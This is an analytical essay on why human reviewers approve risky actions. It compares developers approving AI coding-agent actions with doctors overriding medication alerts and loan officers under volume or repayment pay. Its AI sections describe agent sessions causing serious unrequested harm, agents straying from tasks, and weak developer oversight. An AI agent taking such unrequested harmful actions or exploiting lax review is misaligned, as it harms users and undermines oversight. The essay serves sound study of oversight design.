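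The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session. Suppose that in each mode, 10 of every 100,000 sessions cause serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all 10. If they also flag 149 other manual sessions and 407 other auto mode sessions, the harmful shares are 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the modes are equally dangerous.

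Users also choose which mode to work in. Kunsman checks actions by hand when a mistake could be catastrophic, and Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes to production systems. Manual sessions may therefore involve riskier work. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one. The published figures don't show which difference matters more.

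The manual sessions suggest that some developers approve seriously harmful actions even when the systems are real, though an allow-rule may have let some of those actions run without a prompt. The sessions don't show whether the developers bore any of the damage, and the argument from incentives would require that evidence.

### How developers say no without a prompt

Outside permission prompts, developers often object to agents' work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in about 46%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Only 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in the changes that developers saved to their projects.

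These developers are early adopters, and an AI model classified most of their messages, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the figures are evidence against a general reluctance to say no. Developers can correct an agent by typing a sentence, and they benefit from objecting because it fixes a problem they can see, as with rejected plans.

Developers may be worse at stopping harm that reaches only the people who later use their software. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the saved code. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where agents had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people had written all of it. Yet developers pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session. They could have lacked the incentive to push back more, or the expertise to spot vulnerabilities. The two kinds of session may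 also have involved different kinds of software.

Wu and colleagues asked the same developers how they reviewed the agent's code and its actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these careful reviewers, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey didn't ask how risky each action was, so some of these approvals may have been sensible.

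Careful reviewers of code relax when they approve actions, possibly because actions are harder to trace. Code stays in the project, where colleagues can read it and see who accepted it. A command may leave no trace in the code, and only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions, so q in the reviewer's formula would be lower for commands. Code is also easier to inspect, which may explain some of the difference. Developers who examined the line-by-line record of changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands, though they may just be more careful people.

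Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Learning about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless. More likely, some other trait leads developers both to hear about problems and to approve quickly.

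Fewer careful approvals do not always mean less oversight. Wu and colleagues cite usage records from Anthropic in which experienced users both auto-approved actions and interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole. Watching this way can protect a developer from an agent that gradually strays from its task, but an interruption comes too late to stop a single command that deletes a database.

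### Approving code to avoid rewriting it

Code review provides evidence that saying no can create work for reviewers that approving doesn't. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The effort of reading the code can't fully explain these approvals, because the developers also want to avoid the rewrite, and only approving lets them do that. This is more direct evidence for the first premise of the argument from incentives than anything in the data on permission prompts.

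Pressure from others may add to the temptation. Developers who agreed more strongly that they approve such code also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with other people, although the correlation was weak (0.21). One respondent complained that the AI wrote so many lines per change that it added more work than it saved, and that "we are very pressured to use it." In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

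However, almost as many respondents, 46%, worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. They seem to expect some mistakes to have consequences for them, but not serious enough or soon enough to make every rewrite worthwhile.

Developers may also review AI-written code less carefully than they say they do. Only 7% told Wu and colleagues that they review pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as others, and 57% said they pay more attention to whether such changes are too large or complex. Yet Salerno and colleagues noted that pull requests co-written by AI merge faster. To find out whether reviewers are lenient, researchers would need to compare changes of similar size and difficulty, and check how many defects reviewers let through when a deadline was close.

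## Doctors overriding medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record. It can warn that the patient is allergic to the drug, that the dose is too high for their kidneys, or that the drug interacts badly with another one they take. Some warnings appear next to the order, while others interrupt the doctor, who must then change the order or override the warning, often by picking a reason from a list. A "hard stop" blocks the order, though the doctor can sometimes get around it, for example by calling the pharmacy.

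An override lets an order go ahead despite a sign of trouble, so it corresponds to approving an AI agent's request, and cancelling the order corresponds to denying it. An important difference is that the doctor wrote the order and the machine raised the alert, so a doctor who overrides is relying on their own judgment, while a developer who approves a command is relying on the agent's. Automation bias would also have the opposite effect, because a doctor who trusted the machine too much would cancel too many orders.

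### How many warnings doctors override

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For drug interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives a pooled rate of 90%, while O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found 79.8%. Override rates vary so much between hospitals that neither average is a good guide to the rate at any one of them.

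*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 5.1 million drug orders in two Saudi hospitals set off 4.4 million alerts. There were 38 alerts per 100 drugs for outpatients and 323 per 100 for inpatients. Doctors overrode 95% of the alerts.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that staff at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as an allergy in the patient's record. The rest were for a related drug.

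### Whether the overrides were right

Researchers usually assess whether an override was appropriate by asking pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's chart. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, these reviewers considered 83% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 12% to 87.5% for kidney warnings and 0% to 84% for drug interaction warnings. Reviewers within the same study agreed closely, so much of the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts and the criteria. Two of the studies covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011, but their reviewers judged 12% and 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate. The higher figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which sampled only the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, even though one would expect a smaller share of their overrides to be appropriate.

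Experts often accepted a reason such as "will monitor as recommended", although Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the doctors did the monitoring. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that they see so many false alarms that they expect them and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

Even a reliable figure for appropriate overrides would depend partly on how many of the software's alerts are false. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 alerts are false. A doctor who overrides all of them unread is right 90% of the time but catches none of the real problems. Another doctor heeds 80 of the 100 real warnings and 100 of the false ones. That doctor's overrides are right about 98% of the time, which looks only slightly better, even though the doctor catches 80% of the real problems.

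Doctors in Alabama overrode serious alerts almost as often as the rest. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction and 98.9% of the others. The rate was also almost the same whether or not the patient had received the drug before. Some of the listed reactions may have been wrong or irrelevant to the drug, but a doctor who was weighing each alert would surely have treated the serious ones more differently from the rest.

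Some of these overrides seem to hurt patients. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study that found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, with odds about six times as high. Potential events did not necessarily injure anyone, and the overrides did not necessarily cause the whole difference, because the sickest patients may have both riskier orders and more complications. An earlier study, Wong, Amato and Seger's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), started from more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care and found that the vast majority of overrides were appropriate. It identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after an inappropriate override.

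It is less clear that patients would be safer if doctors heeded more of the current warnings. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) found only eight good enough studies comparing care with and without interaction alerts, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts changed what doctors prescribed, but harmful interactions fell only slightly, possibly by chance, and deaths did not fall.

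### When overriding almost everything is correct

A warning can be accurate and still not justify changing the order. Suppose a substitute drug would reduce the patient's health by 1 unit on average, because it works less well, and the interaction would reduce it by 20. By the organisation's formula, the doctor should change the order only if the chance of the interaction is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the real chance is 2%, overriding the alert is the right decision every time, even when the interaction then harms the patient.

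A Korean hospital tested a new system that checked orders for drugs that prevent blood clots (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026, *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*). The system raised 88 alerts in two days of testing. All 88 correctly applied its rules or model, and pharmacists considered 78 relevant, but only 12 orders needed a pharmacist to step in. A reviewer who judged every alert perfectly would therefore have let 86% of the flagged orders stand.

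Software suppliers may have their own reason to warn too often. People can blame the supplier if a patient is injured and the software gave no warning, but the supplier loses very little when needless warnings waste doctors' time.

### What a warning costs the doctor

Dismissing an alert takes hardly any time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took about 71 hours, or roughly five seconds each. Reading them properly would take much longer. At the Saudi inpatient rate, a doctor who ordered 30 drugs would face about 97 alerts, which would take eight minutes at five seconds each and 48 minutes at 30 seconds.

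Alerts also interrupt doctors in the middle of other tasks. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the patient's resuscitation status, which "right then is not a priority".

A doctor who heeds the warning has to find another drug, check that one too, and perhaps call the colleague who prescribed the first. Denying the original prescription therefore creates extra work, which the doctor can postpone by overriding the alert and promising to monitor the patient.

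An injury, by contrast, is rare, may appear after the doctor's shift has ended, and tends to have other possible causes. A patient on the blood thinner warfarin may bleed because of a second drug, but warfarin can also cause bleeding by itself. In the reviewer's formula, q is therefore low even though h, which could include a malpractice case, is high. However, the software records the override, which raises q because an investigator who suspected a mistake could find out who made it.

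The incentive argument fits this situation well, but it doesn't easily explain the Alabama results. A life-threatening reaction should raise h and make doctors noticeably more willing to change the order. They hardly responded, which suggests that most had stopped reading the alerts. The effort of reading and long experience of false alarms together explain that better than the inconvenience of changing an order does.

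### Workload, repetition and useful information

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these explanations. They studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York over three and a half years. Each year, a typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts and more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

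Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept alerts, but each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to six newly introduced reminders.

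This is evidence against simple habituation, but it is weaker for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, which left little room for acceptance to fall. The workload measure is also crude, since a part-time doctor may see few patients in a year and still have to rush through each visit. Ignoring a repeated reminder can also be sensible, since the clinician has already considered it.

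Doctors override far fewer alerts when the warning contains something they didn't know. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts, based on genetic tests, that warned that a patient would break down common painkillers such as ibuprofen unusually slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% in each of five years, so doctors didn't seem to tire of them.

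Most of the overrides were for patients who had already taken drugs of this type. For those patients, doctors overrode 60% of the alerts. Judging from the other figures, they overrode only 37 of 949 alerts, or 4%, for everyone else. Emergency doctors, who are usually short of time, also overrode 4%, while rheumatologists overrode 57%, probably in part because their patients had used such painkillers for years. Doctors also heeded the warning more often when the patient's genes made the problem worse.

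Doctors can reverse their own orders when the warning is specific. But switching painkillers is relatively easy because there are alternatives, so the study can't separate the effect of the specific information from the ease of switching.

### Fewer warnings, required reasons and quiet reminders

Hospitals can grade drug interactions by severity and interrupt doctors only for the most serious. Nine Dutch intensive care units tested this in a randomised trial with 9,887 patients, switching at different times to alerts for high-risk combinations only. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the number of high-risk combinations given to patients fell by 12%. Five of the units had previously used broader alerts, but the other four had used none, so part of the improvement may have come from having any alerts at all.

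Cutting the number of alerts doesn't guarantee that doctors will heed the rest. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* notes that override rates remained high even after adjustments that removed many alerts. Having fewer alerts could still benefit a hospital, because doctors would lose less time. The same reasoning favours giving reviewers of AI fewer and better-chosen requests.

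Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert may not make them think more carefully. It adds a little work to every override, justified or not, and when doctors can enter a reason with one click, the hospital learns almost nothing about why they went ahead. In Alabama, 42.8% of the reasons were "Interaction noted, will take precautions" and another 29.1% were "Chart Review: No action". In the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason.

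An experiment in India instead used warnings that required no response from doctors (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026, *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*). The researchers worked with HealthPlix, the country's largest electronic medical records platform for doctors. They randomly assigned 473 doctors, all working alone in their clinics, to see interacting drugs highlighted in red as they typed, with an explanation at the bottom of the screen. Another 1,228 saw no warnings. Over a month, the warnings reduced dangerous combinations by 8.6%, from about two per doctor per day.

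Part of the reduction came from doctors removing a drug after seeing a warning. But as the month went on, they also became less likely to prescribe the combinations at all, including some that the software had never flagged to them, so the warnings had also worked as feedback. Doctors saw as many patients as before, and the effect did not fade from week to week.

During a pilot, HealthPlix had added a notice telling doctors that the warnings would not appear on the patient's printed copy. Shao and colleagues explain that they didn't want doctors to change prescriptions merely for fear of what patients would see. The doctors improved without facing any new personal consequence for mistakes, which is more consistent with missing information than with poor incentives.

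The effect was still modest, since more than 90% of the dangerous combinations remained. The comparison group had no alerts, so the experiment doesn't show that quiet warnings work better than pop-ups. Shao and colleagues estimate that the warnings could save 134 lives a year, but they extrapolated that figure from prescriptions, and the evidence reviewed by Holbrook and colleagues gives reason to doubt that prescribing fewer interacting drugs reduces injuries.

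### A block that worked too well

In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger measure at two Philadelphia hospitals. They chose two drugs that doctors should rarely combine, warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", which made it a strong case for a warning that was hard to override.

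*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, into two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs, as was already hospital practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

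Clinicians could get around the block either by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They did the latter for only seven alerts.

| | Near-absolute block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered, or would have triggered, the alert | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57% | 13.5% |
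| Patients with a recorded treatment delay or omission | 4 | None reported |

The block quadrupled the share of orders that clinicians gave up, although its effect declined after the first three months. Four patients, however, received a drug they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection did not receive it. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The alerts had involved 52 patients in that group, so about one in 13 was affected. The hospital's ethics board considered this serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months.

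None of the four patients was harmed as a result. The board had at first hesitated to allow a control group because it was so sure that the block would help.

The main measure of success counted every abandoned order as a "desired response", even if the patient needed both drugs. A wrong denial could therefore improve the score, so the measure could not have revealed the problem.

The reviewer's formula shows how this can happen. Let a be the trouble of getting past the block. Approving the order now costs the doctor pqδh + a, so the threshold for giving it up becomes:

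p > (d − a) / (qδh)

If d is 1 and qδh is 4, as before, setting a to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 25% to 12.5%. If a is greater than 1, the doctor gives up every order, however safe, unless they mind the patient going without the drug. A block makes doctors give up more orders without helping them tell which patients need the combination.

Even so, the trial doesn't establish that the block did more harm than good. The researchers checked every month for delayed treatment, but they did not compare how many patients bled. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that this would require a further review of medical records. The board had to weigh four known delays against any bleeding the block had prevented, which nobody had counted. Drug regulators face a similar difficulty, except that they can more easily see the harm from approving a drug than the harm from delaying it.

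Strom later said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?* that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously". The example was a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. A block can also work well when a mistaken denial does little damage, as with a duplicate blood test, where the patient usually has the first result. Mistakenly blocking an antibiotic is riskier because it may leave the patient untreated. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned after only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital saved $183,586 in two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone.

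### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Newer systems are designed to predict which warnings matter for a particular patient. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that one such system, MedAware, raised almost 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba Medical Center in Israel than the hospital's old rules. The alerts were five times as relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescriptions. If "eight times" means changes per alert, the total number of changes fell by about 92%. Whether that is a loss depends on how many of the old changes helped patients.

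Hiding a warning in effect approves the order, so a filter's wrong approvals need counting too. Jeong and colleagues counted them by having pharmacists review every order, including those without an alert. The system missed none of the errors the pharmacists found, but the tests lasted only a few days at each hospital and included few errors. The system still raised alerts for 19% to 32% of orders, and these went to pharmacists, whose job is to check prescriptions, rather than to busy doctors.

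A more capable program can also be less accurate at finding problems. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* found that the model flagged more interactions in intensive care patients than an established rule-based reference did, but with lower specificity, meaning more apparent false alarms. Some of these may have been real interactions that the reference missed.

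*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes filters that learn from how individual doctors respond to alerts, and notes that the evidence for them comes from single hospitals. A filter trained on the responses of the doctors in Alabama would learn to hide warnings about life-threatening reactions almost as readily as warnings about nausea. Masud and colleagues suggest using the patient's history instead. In 70% of their alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Hiding those alerts could remove most of the unnecessary ones, but a record that a nurse gave the drug doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it. An earlier doctor may have overridden the same warning without reading it, so the filter would also need to check what happened to the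 patient afterwards.

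## Loan officers paid for approving or for repayment

A bank can pay loan officers for every loan they approve or only for loans that borrowers repay, without changing the applications. This makes lending the cleanest test of the third premise of the argument from incentives, that reviewers respond to what they themselves stand to lose. Lending also resembles the situation in the second premise, because a commission arrives soon after an approval, while a borrower may take months to default, and the bank, not the officer, loses the money. In the two main studies, officers judged applications without any AI, so the results concern incentives rather than trust in machines.

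### Three contracts for the same applications

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper report an experiment in which just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks made 14,675 lending decisions. The typical officer was 35 and had worked in banking for ten years. The applications were real requests for unsecured small business loans of $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed them, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers saw only what the lender had known when it decided.

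Each session contained six applications. Four borrowers had repaid, one had defaulted, and the lender had turned down the sixth, which counted as a bad loan. The officers didn't know this mix. Under the baseline contract, written [20, 0, 10], an officer earned 20 rupees (about 45 US cents) for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that ended in default, and 10 rupees for declining. If the chance of default is p, approving pays 20(1 − p) rupees on average, so an officer who cared only about money should decline when p is above 50%.

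| Pay | Contract | Decline above | Earned by approving all six | Earned by judging all six correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | [20, 20, 0] | Never | 120 | 80 |
| Weak pay for repayment | [20, 0, 10] | 50% | 80 | 100 |
| Strong pay for repayment | [50, −100, 0] | 33% | 0 | 200 |

An officer on volume pay would earn 40 rupees less by judging every application correctly than by approving them all. Judging correctly would earn the officer 20 rupees more than approving them all under weak pay, and 200 rupees more under strong pay.

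Strong pay also matched the bank's interests most closely. Cole and colleagues put the lender's margin at around 30% and assume that it recovered 10% of a defaulted loan. On these figures, the bank would gain 30 on every 100 lent to a good borrower and lose 90 on every 100 lent to a bad one, so it should decline any loan with more than a 25% chance of default.

### Approvals, reading and profit

The table gives simple averages for officers who received their pay straight after the session.

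| Result | Volume pay | Weak pay | Strong pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 84% | 72% | 69% |
| Defaulting loans declined | 19% | 28% | 39% |
| Applications declined that the lender had also declined | 29% | 51% | 48% |
| Good loans wrongly declined | 13% | 22% | 25% |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 64% | 64% |
| Profit per approved loan | $648 | $693 | $801 |
| Profit per application | $555 | $530 | $576 |

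Volume pay raised approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with weak pay, after adjustment for differences between officers and applications. This strongly supports the third premise, because officers were randomly assigned a contract in each session. Strong pay lowered approvals by at most 4 points overall, but lowered approvals of defaulting loans by 6 to 11 points. It also raised profit per approved loan by $149 to $176.

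Officers were right about 64% of the time under every contract, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed all of this. Comparing defaulted loans with repaid ones, and assuming bell curves as before, gives a d′ of roughly 0.25 under volume pay, 0.2 under weak pay and 0.4 under strong pay. Volume pay therefore seems to have moved the officers' criterion and left their sensitivity almost unchanged, while strong pay may have improved their sensitivity a little. All three d′ values are very low, partly because the defaulting borrowers had already passed the lender's own screening.

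Officers on strong pay read more, opening about 0.4 more sections of each application than officers on weak pay. The average was about five. In half of the sessions, officers had to buy access to most sections out of an allowance and could keep whatever they didn't spend. In those sessions, strong pay increased spending on information by roughly 40 to 60%. Volume pay didn't clearly reduce reading, even though it gave officers no financial reason to read.

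The profit figures support the argument from incentives less strongly. Per application, the bank would have earned slightly more under volume pay than under weak pay, though the difference could be due to chance. Most applicants repaid and officers could barely tell who wouldn't, so declining more applicants mainly turned away good customers. The figures leave out applications the lender had declined, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Volume pay did look harmful in the sessions where information cost money. In those sessions, profit per approved loan was $166 lower than under weak pay.

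An organisation may therefore do best by approving nearly everyone if its applicants are generally profitable and its reviewers can't spot the bad ones. In that case, volume pay would usefully encourage reviewers to approve more applicants.

### Officers who declined at their own expense

Officers on volume pay still declined 16% of applications, giving up 20 rupees each time. They were selective, declining 29% of the applications that the lender had rejected but only 13% of the good ones.

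Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers were protecting their reputations and careers. Older officers, who had fewer working years left, read less, while officers from private banks, where promotion probably depends more on performance, read more. In the reviewer's formula, these concerns would make a wrong approval worse for the reviewer, as conscience does.

Effort varied more between officers than between pay schemes. Under weak incentive pay, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th percentile, while moving from weak to strong incentive pay raised effort by 23%. A bank that wanted careful screening might gain as much from choosing its officers well as from changing how it pays them.

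The experiment may exaggerate or understate how often volume-paid officers refuse loans at work. Officers may have been more careful because researchers were watching, or less careful because no manager would see a loan go bad. No applicant complained about a refusal, so the experiment tests whether officers respond to a cost but is weak evidence of how much friction a real refusal causes.

### Late pay, money at risk and inflated ratings

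In some sessions, officers received their incentive pay three months later. The delay reduced the measures of screening effort by 5% to 14%. It also eliminated the benefit of strong pay, because officers who waited for it spent no more on information than officers who received weak pay immediately. They may have needed the money sooner, or doubted that they would still be at the same bank when it came.

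Delay had no detectable effect on the Czech drivers, but they already had their speeding tickets when the study measured how fast they drove. The loan officers were working for money they hadn't yet received. Their situation is closer to that of a reviewer who must decide how carefully to check today because of a consequence that might come in three months.

It still doesn't reproduce that position exactly, because it delayed both the rewards and the penalties. A commission paid at once, with consequences for default only later, should push officers further toward approval. Delaying volume pay left approvals about as high as before, although the approved loans showed signs of being more profitable.

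Cole and colleagues also gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, enough to cover the most they could lose by approving bad loans under strong incentive pay. Without this money, an officer's incentive pay for a session couldn't fall below zero, however many bad loans they approved. Officers who received it read somewhat more and approved somewhat fewer loans, but both differences could be due to chance, and profits did not clearly improve. Banks do something similar when they claw back bonuses. Clawbacks and deferred pay could also be used for people who review AI.

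Pay may also affect how risky an application looks to a loan officer. The officers rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100, and the researchers told them the ratings did not affect their earnings. Cole and colleagues write that volume pay inflated these ratings by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, but their main results show a smaller increase of 0.13 to 0.16. That increase falls to about zero after adjusting for which officer rated which application, so the evidence for inflation is weak.

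If the inflation is real, officers may be looking less carefully and so finding fewer warning signs, raising ratings to make approvals look respectable, or coming to believe that profitable approvals are safe. In each case, a manager who read only the ratings would think that a lenient officer had approved safer loans.

### A bonus for volume at an American bank

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a similar change in pay with real loans. In January 2005, a large US bank moved about half of its small business loan officers in New England from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. The bank chose them by which of two old personnel systems held their records. The two groups and their applications had looked much alike in the previous year, so the comparison is nearly as good as a randomised one.

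The bank wanted its officers to go out and find customers, and a volume bonus is a natural way to pay for that. Half of an officer's score depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. However, Agarwal and Ben-David found no increase in the number or quality of applications. Officers found it easier to earn the bonus by lending more to the people who were applying anyway.

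The number of loans rose by 31% and their average size by 15%. About 17% of the loans were for more than the customer had requested, compared with 3% of loans made by officers on fixed pay. The share of loans that fell at least 90 days behind within a year rose from 4.2% to 5.2%, a 24% increase.

*Perverse Incentives at the Banks?* (Agarwal and Wang, 2009), an earlier analysis of the same change, reports that the share of applications that became loans rose from 32% to 47% among officers on the bonus, and from 32% to 36% among those on fixed pay. The average time per application fell by 21% in the bonus group. Officers may have checked less carefully, but the bonus also paid them to be quick, so some of the fall may reflect less waiting.

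The loans added by the bonus were probably much riskier than the group's average loan. The bonus group made 2,548 loans in 2004, of which 107 defaulted, and 3,680 loans in 2005, of which 192 defaulted. If the group would have repeated its 2004 results without the bonus, then the bonus added 1,132 loans, of which 85, or 7.5%, defaulted.

Agarwal and Wang estimate that the scheme cost the bank $6.9 million. They assume the bank earned a 2% fee on each loan and lost half of each loan that defaulted, and they leave out interest. On those assumptions, the bank would have lost money on its 2004 loans too, because a default rate of 4.2% costs 2.1% of the amount lent, more than the 2% it earned in fees. The scheme added about $600 million in lending, so an interest margin of only 1.2% after funding costs would have cancelled the estimated loss. The loss to the bank is much less certain than the extra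 defaults, which are well documented.

### How bad loans passed the bank's checks

To guard against careless approvals, the bank made officers ineligible for the bonus if a later review found unsatisfactory work in more than 5% of their approvals. The rule didn't prevent the rise in defaults, probably because the paperwork looked fine. The borrowers' credit scores were no worse than before, and a model based on the previous year's loans predicted no increase in defaults.

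Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers stopped acting on "soft" information, such as a bad impression from an interview, when it counted against an applicant. They infer this from the extra defaults, since nobody recorded the impressions. If they are right, a second reviewer who read only the paperwork could not have noticed what the officer ignored.

Among officers on the bonus, risk ratings no longer predicted which borrowers would default. On a scale where 10 means very high risk, the average rating for new loans in the bonus group fell from 5.38 to 4.93 while defaults rose. Agarwal and Ben-David find no clear change in the ratings of approved applications after adjustment, so the drop isn't firm evidence that officers understated the risk.

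Career concerns seem to have mattered here too. Agarwal and Wang found that the default rate in the bonus group rose from 3.5% to 4.7% for officers aged 25 to 34, and from 4.5% to 6.6% for those over 55. Older officers may have handled different loans, but the pattern matches the one in India, where older officers made less effort.

The bank's risk managers checked defaults every month, but they still took about a year to notice the problem. At the start of 2006 they recommended ending the scheme, and the bank returned everyone to a fixed salary.

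### Loan officers who review an algorithm

More recent studies cover officers who work with AI. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined a Chinese lender whose officers had the final say over an AI's recommendations. The AI had previously decided alone, but a cap on interest rates made it reject so many applicants that the rejections held back the lender's growth. Officers now read the AI's report, meet the applicant online for about 30 minutes, and decide.

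The AI had recommended denial for 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. Officers had to overrule the AI to approve these loans, so they were being lenient toward applicants rather than deferring to the AI. A target for the number of loans would encourage officers to overrule an AI that recommends denying risky loans and to follow one that recommends approving them.

On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. In the median case there was almost no difference, and officers did better than the AI 52% of the time. The comparison depends on an assumption about what the lender would have earned by lending the money elsewhere when the AI recommended against a loan. It also covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any bad loans that the AI recommended and officers rejected.

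Variation in officers' decisions fits the argument from incentives better than the average does. Officers did worse, relative to the AI, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target, and when they had personal ties to the borrower. Their decisions were better when their notes contained information the AI would have struggled to use, such as whether relatives would support the borrower.

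In July 2024, the lender began explicitly including the default rate of each officer's loans in their evaluation. Chen and colleagues found that personal ties and Friday deadlines did less damage after the change, and that officers made better use of what they had learned from applicants. But falling behind colleagues remained as harmful as before, and complicated applications and tiredness did more harm. The change apparently gave officers a reason to think harder but no more time to do it. Every officer moved to the new rule on the same date, so other changes at the lender could also have contributed.

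Replacing human underwriters with an algorithm also removes their incentives. In a randomised experiment with car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The gap was wider at approval thresholds where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, but it was also wider for complex loans, so incentives explain only part of it.

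Human reviewers can also be right to be stricter than the AI. The online lender LendingClub picked some borrowers at random for verification, which allowed a person to review the algorithm's pricing. *Second Opinions* found that verification raised interest rates, even among borrowers who looked identical on paper, and that the increases helped predict who would default. Raising a rate is milder than refusing a loan and may cause the reviewer less trouble.

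Encouraging officers to disagree with an algorithm would not be enough. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators improved decisions mainly when they overrode an algorithm that seemed to contradict itself, and made decisions worse when they disagreed too much.

### Why AI review is harder to pay for

Banks can measure default and trace each one to the officer who approved the loan. The Indian lender counted a loan as bad once the borrower was at least 60 days late, and more than 90% of its defaults happened within five months. But if customer data leaks from a company that uses AI agents, the cause may be any of thousands of approved commands, or several that were harmless on their own. The company might never learn enough to apply the −100 penalty in a contract like [50, −100, 0].

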